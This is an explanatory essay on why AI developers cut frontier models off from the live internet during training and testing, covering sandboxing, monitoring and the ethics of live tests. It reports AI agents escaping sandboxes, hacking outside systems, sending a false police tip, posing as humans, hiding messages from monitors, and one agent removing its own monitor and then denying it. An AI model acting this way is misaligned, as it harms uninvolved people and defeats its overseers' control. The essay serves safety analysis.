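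Anthropic said it released computer use while the technology was still clumsy because it preferred to find safety problems with a model that did not yet need its stricter safeguards, rather than add the ability later to a more dangerous one. It also built systems to steer Claude away from some activities, including using government websites, because of that year's American election. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that OpenAI advised against using ChatGPT agent for critical tasks.

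These products relied on a different kind of restriction from WebGPT's. WebGPT could not submit a form because its software had no command for it. Operator could submit one, so its safety depended on the model asking for approval when it should and on the user reading the request. That can work when somebody is waiting for the result, but in training or testing, a developer may run the same task thousands of times with no user present to approve anything.

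### Models still in development

Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had trained Claude to use a computer by practicing on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety reasons, it had not given the model internet access during that training. So at least one developer was already restricting internet access more strictly in training than in use two years before the decisions of 2026.

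OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. Casey Chu, who worked on it, told an interviewer that they give the model its tools, "lock it in a room, and it experiments". He was explaining how the model learned which tool to use, so the remark doesn't show whether the virtual machines were connected to the internet.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the Hugging Face incident that it had used sandboxes for certain training and evaluation datasets and had disabled internet access "for some tasks". Sandboxes without internet access could still reach the package service through which the agents got out.

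Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier (most advanced) models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. Some work was still on hold in mid-August.

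### Anthropic's decision of 9 October

*Investigating unintended model actions*, Anthropic's report on the false police tip and similar cases, announced that the company had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cutoff had previously covered only cybersecurity evaluations and some others Anthropic considered high-risk, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary described the change more loosely, as restricting some types of internet access during testing.

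Reports of the decision mention no exceptions within internal evaluations, but the rule does not cover everything Anthropic does with Claude. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards follow separate practices, which Anthropic published on 31 August. These also make "no internet access" the default for hacking tests. If a test needs a connection, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model exceeds its assigned scope. Anthropic's own staff still use Claude as an agent, usually with monitoring.

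The announcement was also about evaluations, not training. By then, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and had added automatic monitoring to its higher-risk training tasks. Blocking by default makes accidental access much less likely, but it is a weaker commitment than training entirely offline because an operator can still permit a connection.

Anthropic restricted internet access mainly because it could not yet rely on its models to behave as intended. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports the company's view that alignment training might not be enough to prevent unintended actions, and that more capable models require layers of safeguards, restricted access and continuous monitoring.

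The cutoff will last until Anthropic has established that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like the cases in the report. In Anthropic's tests, its new detection tools blocked all of those cases. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the cases when it ran the tests. Its browser safeguards of November 2025 had also looked strong until professional testers tried new attacks on them. To show that the new tools are reliable, Anthropic would need to use them to catch behaviour it had not seen before, and it has not said how much of that evidence would be enough.

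### OpenAI's decision of 23 October

OpenAI announced two weeks later that it had already removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training and built "an offline world" for them, according to a company post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

ETV Bharat dates the new method from 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training after a pause. But the same post describes a model getting out of the offline world on 20 September, so OpenAI must have been using the method by then. On 1 October, OpenAI resumed with a stronger barrier because the arrangement had already failed once.

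Inside the offline world, models use browsers, other applications and programming tools. The web pages are stored copies, so models can practise searching and following links without sending anything to the real sites. OpenAI also restricts which other agents each agent can communicate with. This matters because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had shared login details and messages.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI weighed the value of a live internet connection for teaching a model to browse against the risk that a capable, misaligned agent could use it to affect systems outside the company's control. OpenAI did not think that alignment research, its monitoring or the security of the internet's infrastructure was good enough for it to accept that risk. Including infrastructure security is unusual, because OpenAI can improve its own monitoring but has little control over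 how well other people secure their servers.

The rule leaves room for several kinds of connection:

- **Some evaluations.** OpenAI said that neither training nor *most* evaluation needed the live internet, which implies that a few tests might.
- **Supporting services.** Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident the company kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who or what is making a request). Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, likewise reports that OpenAI considered complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing needed outside connections.
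- **Released products.** These are outside the rule altogether.

OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet To Prevent Rogue Agents*. This wording allows an authorised logging service to contact one outside address, as long as a model cannot use the service to reach anything else. An air gap, which allows no outside connection, would be a much stricter standard.

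OpenAI will keep the rule until its safeguards improve enough to justify broader access. It has given no date or measurable test for this. Like Anthropic, it has therefore made disconnection the default, and anyone who wants a model reconnected has to justify it. Nakano and colleagues argued for roughly the same approach in 2021.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) restated the rule, this time as training with no *live* internet access. It also described network barriers that cut the entire training cluster off from the internet. This sounds stricter than the October reports of connections kept for logging and similar purposes. OpenAI may have removed those connections by then, or it may have meant only that the models' own machines have no route to the internet.

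### The layers now in use

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Both companies now combine several layers. Suppose a tester gives an unreleased agent the street-party task on a practice copy of the council's website, but the copy fails to load. The agent tries to find the real site, much as one of Anthropic's research models did with a government form.

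The network should refuse the request first, because nobody has expressly permitted its destination. In hacking tests, Anthropic wants the environment to have only one outside connection, to the interface that the surrounding software uses to send text to the model. The keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot take them. OpenAI designs its network so that compromising one machine or service is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

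An agent that breaks out of OpenAI's sandbox still has to escape the virtual machine that the sandbox runs in and get past further barriers around the whole cluster. OpenAI wants these limits to hold even against a sustained and sophisticated attack. An agent that had only misunderstood its task would be unlikely to get that far, but the agents that reached Hugging Face were skilled at finding flaws.

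Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past the barriers. Anthropic has a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

At OpenAI, small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is among the most serious, OpenAI's teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

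An hour is short compared with the runs in Anthropic's accidental break-ins, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. But it would be too long for some individual actions. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for only about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it in that time. Blocking such an action beforehand is much safer, if the classifier recognises it.

In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools once a model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November, it was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models with tools.

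Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If a barrier and a monitor each miss one attempt in 20, and their failures are independent, only one attempt in 400 gets past both. But a very capable model may be better than average at evading both. A single mistake can also defeat both, such as a settings file that opens the network and sets the monitor to allow internet access.

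### Testing the barrier before a run

Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators include a rehearsal. The evaluator first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The rehearsal takes place under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only to another closed environment. The evaluator must also verify the network settings before every evaluation.

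Testing for a way out in advance addresses the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents, but it offers less assurance against a model that hides what it finds. A few tests may also miss a weakness that appears once in a thousand runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and contact agents they should be isolated from. It uses the results in its safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This extends the tripwire idea from 2021, although the models are now told to look for a way out.

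Evaluators also have to confirm that each task has a solution, since an agent that cannot finish a task often starts looking elsewhere. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left the connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise.

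### Why released products stay online

When Anthropic extended its cutoff in October, it announced no change to web access in the products it sells. OpenAI also still offers agents that use live websites.

OpenAI attributes the difference to the model's stage of development. During training, the company is still changing the model and has little evidence of how it will behave, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It requires a safety review before staff can use the model for practical work, and another before release. By then it has more evidence about the model's alignment and can rely more on that and on controls built into the product. The model also needs wider access then to do the work people want from it.

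Anthropic's explanation has more to do with safeguards. Its released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking. Evaluators often have to turn such safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Anthropic therefore exempts customers using its safeguarded models from the practices it asks evaluators to follow.

OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, which supports both explanations. The false police tip fits them less well. Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, nine months before the model sent the tip, and the test did not involve hacking. The main difference from ordinary use was that no customer had chosen the website or was waiting to see what the model did there.

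### What the frameworks and laws require

The safety frameworks of the three largest developers set requirements mainly by capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These levels don't determine whether a model may browse the internet.

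The framework still affected network access indirectly. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, it applied its strictest isolation to work involving Astra. The October rule is broader because it covers frontier training whether or not a model has reached the Critical level. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework to better reflect the environments its models operate in.

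Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led to the limits on outgoing data that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, drawing on RAND's, for models that reach particular capabilities. Both sets of measures are mainly meant to stop someone from stealing a model's weights. Limiting uploads from the machines that store a model does not prevent the model from sending small messages, such as a short form to a police department.

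Legislators have largely left the choice to the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, includes sandboxing as a way to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents to the state. Neither law requires developers to train or test models offline.

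Ghaffary reports that on 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the US government began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. The Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI development and safety, announced the requirement. As reported, it covers what a company does after an incident, not which connections the company may allow. The requirement might have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and its call to the Philadelphia police, but not the 72 days Anthropic took to find the tip.

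## Is the line in the right place

With few legal rules on when a developer may connect a model, the case for treating connection as a separate step depends on the reasons for it. They can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. An AI system in a closed environment can directly harm only what is inside it.
2. A live connection lets the system affect people who never agreed to take part.
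3. Some of those effects happen before anyone notices.
4. Some of them are permanent.
5. Anyone who puts others at risk without asking them should have stronger evidence of safety than someone who risks only their own property.

If these are right, a developer should need stronger evidence to connect a system than to run it offline.

### How well the premises hold up

Events in 2026 support the claim that an internet connection exposes people who never agreed to take part in a test, as neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, compared the Hugging Face attack to a plane on a test flight crashing onto people who weren't passengers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which quotes him, contrasts this with a carmaker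 that lets its staff drive overpowered trucks in a closed arena, where only the staff can get hurt.

There is also good evidence that an AI system's actions can have effects before anyone discovers them, and a quick alert doesn't always help. When an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the first reply, and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, the model continued for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

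The claim about permanence is weaker, because permanent damage on a large scale is still a forecast. Some harm can't be undone, since an intruder can't unread a private message and a developer can't recall every copy of something its model has published. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The leak was far from a disaster. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* points out that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own containment, but treats full escape as hypothetical.

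The premise about closed environments is true almost by definition, so it is less useful than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly believed that environments were closed. People also carry answers and code out of even properly closed systems, much as contractors carried Stuxnet across an air gap.

The last premise is moral, so no incident can prove it. Most people accept something like it in medicine, where researchers normally need a patient's consent. The premise doesn't specify how much stronger the evidence should be.

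### How much more evidence

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. If a failure has probability *p* and would cause damage *D*, then

expected harm = *p* · *D*

If connecting an AI system to the internet makes the possible damage 100 times greater, the developer has to make failure 100 times less likely to keep the expected harm the same.

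Showing this takes a lot of testing. By the calculation used for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, a developer would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that fewer than one run in 100 fails, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. The factor of 100 is invented, and real runs of the same test are rarely independent. The calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same offline as online, which critics of offline testing dispute.

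### Which degree of connection counts

Internet access can mean anything from reading a few stored pages to giving an agent somebody's bank card, so it's fair to ask where the line should be. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls even the term "air gap" underspecified and recommends flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline.

An agent's access to a service is also separate from what it is allowed to do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

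The argument doesn't depend on drawing only one line, though. A developer can ask for more evidence at each step, including the step from reading to acting on somebody's account. Going from no connection to a small one still seems different from the later steps. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that rates sandbox barriers from 0 to 4. At level 2, software enforces a barrier that the agent can't bypass from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it. At level 4, the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox, for instance because there is no network device.

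The writer, working only from public information, rated OpenAI's network barrier in July at about 2. The agents were permitted one connection, to the package service, and it had become a route to the internet. Removing a connection like this, even a narrow one, closes the route, although other weaknesses may remain.

### A model that only talks

A model with no network access can still influence whoever reads its answers. People worried about this long before language models could do much, in a debate about whether anyone could keep a very intelligent AI in a "box".

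In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, tested the idea by playing the AI. He talked by text with a volunteer "gatekeeper", who had to keep talking for at least two hours and could win simply by refusing to let him out. His first two gatekeepers had been sure they would refuse, but both let him out. He later said he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

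These games show that some people who feel certain they would refuse can change their minds, but they don't show much more. Three wins in five games is a tiny sample, and the players were volunteers who knew they were in a game. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine which arguments worked or whether they would work on a trained operator with something real to lose. A person also played the AI, so an actual system might be better or worse at persuading people.

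In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy asked how to build a container for testing an advanced AI whose motives nobody yet knows. They warned that such a system might tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into doing something dangerous.

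The agents of 2026 mostly got out through software flaws or open connections, without having to persuade a gatekeeper. They did deceive people once they were online. Moody (2026) recounts how agents in UK AISI's hacking tests invented human identities and used them for social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated one of its administrators.

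One reason to treat connection as a separate step is that it changes whom a model under test can try to persuade. Offline, the model can reach only its operators, who know what it is and have agreed to work with it. Once connected, it can approach strangers who don't know they are dealing with an AI. The distinction matters much less for a released chatbot, which may talk to millions of people even if it can't open a web page.

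### What an offline test can miss

In August 2026, security companies were arguing about whether to connect their test environments to the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes this as a break with a generation of isolated sandboxes. That somewhat overstates the change, since malware had internet access in three quarters of the papers that Rossow and colleagues reviewed. But connecting a capable hacking agent is a bigger step than letting a spam program download its instructions.

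Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argued that tests can measure a model's abilities only if they resemble the threat as closely as possible. He and others suggested that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular had built the environments behind Anthropic's accidental break-ins, so Lahav knew the risk well, but his company also sells this kind of testing.

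Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought there might already be victims nobody knew about. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said models were being tested on the internet anyway, intentionally or not. If he is right, that is a reason to find the accidental connections rather than add deliberate ones.

Lahav's concern about realism is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. A developer that relied only on those tests would have been overconfident, however many times the model passed them.

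Offline training might also teach a model that submitting forms has no consequences, if every form it submits goes to a mock database. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a model hacking a company knowingly as more alarming than one doing so while mistakenly believing it is in a simulation. Training on copies could make that mistake more common, but there doesn't seem to be good evidence yet on whether it does.

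Using real websites wouldn't necessarily fix this. Signs that the network was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say it was real, but barely changed its behaviour. Developers can instead train a model to treat a copy of a police form as it should treat the real one, and penalise a false tip on either.

The malware laboratories offer a partial answer to Lahav. The GQ team began with everything blocked and opened only the connections an experiment turned out to need. OpenAI likewise built new evaluations from failures it had found in internal use. But it had to see those failures in use first, so offline tests probably can't replace every live one. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, following TechCrunch, notes that it is unclear how training on stored pages compares with training on the open internet.

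### What separation costs

Adler worries about the risk that testing poses to the public, but he also doubts that complete separation would be worthwhile. According to UNN, he told Fortune in October that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they were. He called this a huge overhead and was unsure that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

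An OpenAI security engineer, posting anonymously, made a related complaint about people who ask why the company doesn't just disconnect its models from the internet. The engineer argued that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating and changing the environments. OpenAI says that its stricter research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

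However, Adler's objection applies mainly to a full air gap, and OpenAI chose something less disruptive. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still run their experiments remotely, while the models can access only the offline web. This arrangement is cheaper than moving everyone to Iowa but less secure, because the remote connections remain a possible way in or out.

A company that connects a model early also saves its own time, while somebody else may have to clean up after an attack. If the company considers only the effects on itself, it will tend to connect too soon. If it waits and its competitors don't, only it is delayed. Adler's doubt about acting alone is therefore partly an argument for a common rule.

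Caution can also have drawbacks for users. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine and makes its developers more productive. As agents become more useful, restricting them means giving up more. This is a good reason to revisit restrictions regularly, but greater usefulness doesn't itself make agents safer.

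### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Many security specialists blame bad engineering for the incidents. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that even an openly available model from 2025, with the right software around it, could have escaped and hacked its way through most networks. Ptacek thought the story was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tests frontier models' hacking abilities, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and hadn't taken basic measures to prevent it.

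In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes that when OpenAI rebuilt its overloaded package server in July, it didn't patch an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. AI as Normal Technology agrees that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but doesn't think this makes controlling agents a solved problem.

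Later tests support that caution. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a researcher who had suspected that GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape from a virtual machine and had no doubt after it succeeded. The researcher concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the virtual machine has too many features to attack, and even a display adds to the risk.

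OpenAI's training environment was far from off-the-shelf by the time the company restarted training on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had its own agents attack the environment. According to a company post quoted by ETV Bharat, they found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a difficult route or one that would have set off an alarm. The agents did find previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate with one another.

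Green's doubts about sandboxing center on communication between agents. Agents in separate sandboxes had left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green, quoted by Willison, calls this "the two halves of a worm", meaning text that takes over an agent and an agent that carries the text to the next one. Email could spread such text between people's personal AI assistants, as in the worm Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such instructions, though Green says nobody has seen a worm of this kind outside a laboratory.

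If he is right, a strong sandbox around each agent isn't enough when the agents share a service. Developers would also have to treat a link between two agents as a connection, even if neither can reach the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has added checks to detect models trying to collaborate.

The engineering critics are probably right about what went wrong in July. But their explanation doesn't count against keeping models offline, since leaving out the network connection is one way to build a better sandbox. Researchers are still working on better designs. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that his group published a paper only last year on new software and hardware to make escapes harder. He also points out that outsiders can't fully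 check the companies' accounts, partly because a company has reason not to publish the details of its sandbox.

### One test, three policies

Suppose a developer wants to know what an unreleased agent will do if the council's street-party form stops working. The agent should report the problem, but it might look for a flaw in the website or write to a council employee under a false name. The developer could test this offline, with an allowlist, or on the live internet with monitoring.

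| Policy | What the test can reveal | What it can miss | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with a copy of the council's site | Whether the agent stops, attacks the copy or tries to leave the sandbox | Reactions to real people and unfamiliar sites; good behaviour that depends on thinking the site is real | Mainly the developer, unless the barrier fails |
| Allowlist, with only the council's real site | How the agent handles the real form, and which other sites it tries to reach | What it would have done on the sites that the network blocked | The council, its residents and anyone reachable through its site |
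| Live internet, with monitoring | The agent's whole course of action, including contact with strangers | Anything the monitors fail to recognise | Potentially anyone online |

The developer can answer most of their question with the offline test. An agent that attacks the copy has failed, and the developer can fix the problem without involving the council. A clean result is less informative, because the agent may have recognised that it was a copy or had nobody to write to.

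One advantage of an allowlist is that the developer can ask everyone on it for permission. The council could agree to the test, set aside a dummy street for the application and warn the clerk who handles the forms. The council's permission doesn't cover residents whose records are on the same server, so the developer would still need to limit what the agent can change. But a test limited to an allowlist gets much closer to meeting the moral premise than a live test can, since nobody can ask the whole internet for consent.

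Live testing could reveal behaviour that would go undetected under the other two policies. UK AISI learned how agents used false identities on real people because it had given the agents internet access, but some of the burden of that testing fell on the people the agents contacted.

Monitoring reduces the harm a connected agent can do only if it works in time. An agent that submitted one form a minute could file nearly 150 in the time OpenAI took to stop its model in September. Agents can also weaken the monitoring. Clubic reports that in early October one OpenAI agent, working on an ordinary programming task, switched off alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI said that both had taken routine coding instructions as permission.

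The developer should therefore start offline and move to the council's real site only if the offline copy leaves an important question open and the council agrees. A live test is hard to justify for a broken form. It makes more sense when the question is how an agent treats strangers, but even then the developer could first hire people to play the strangers on a closed network.
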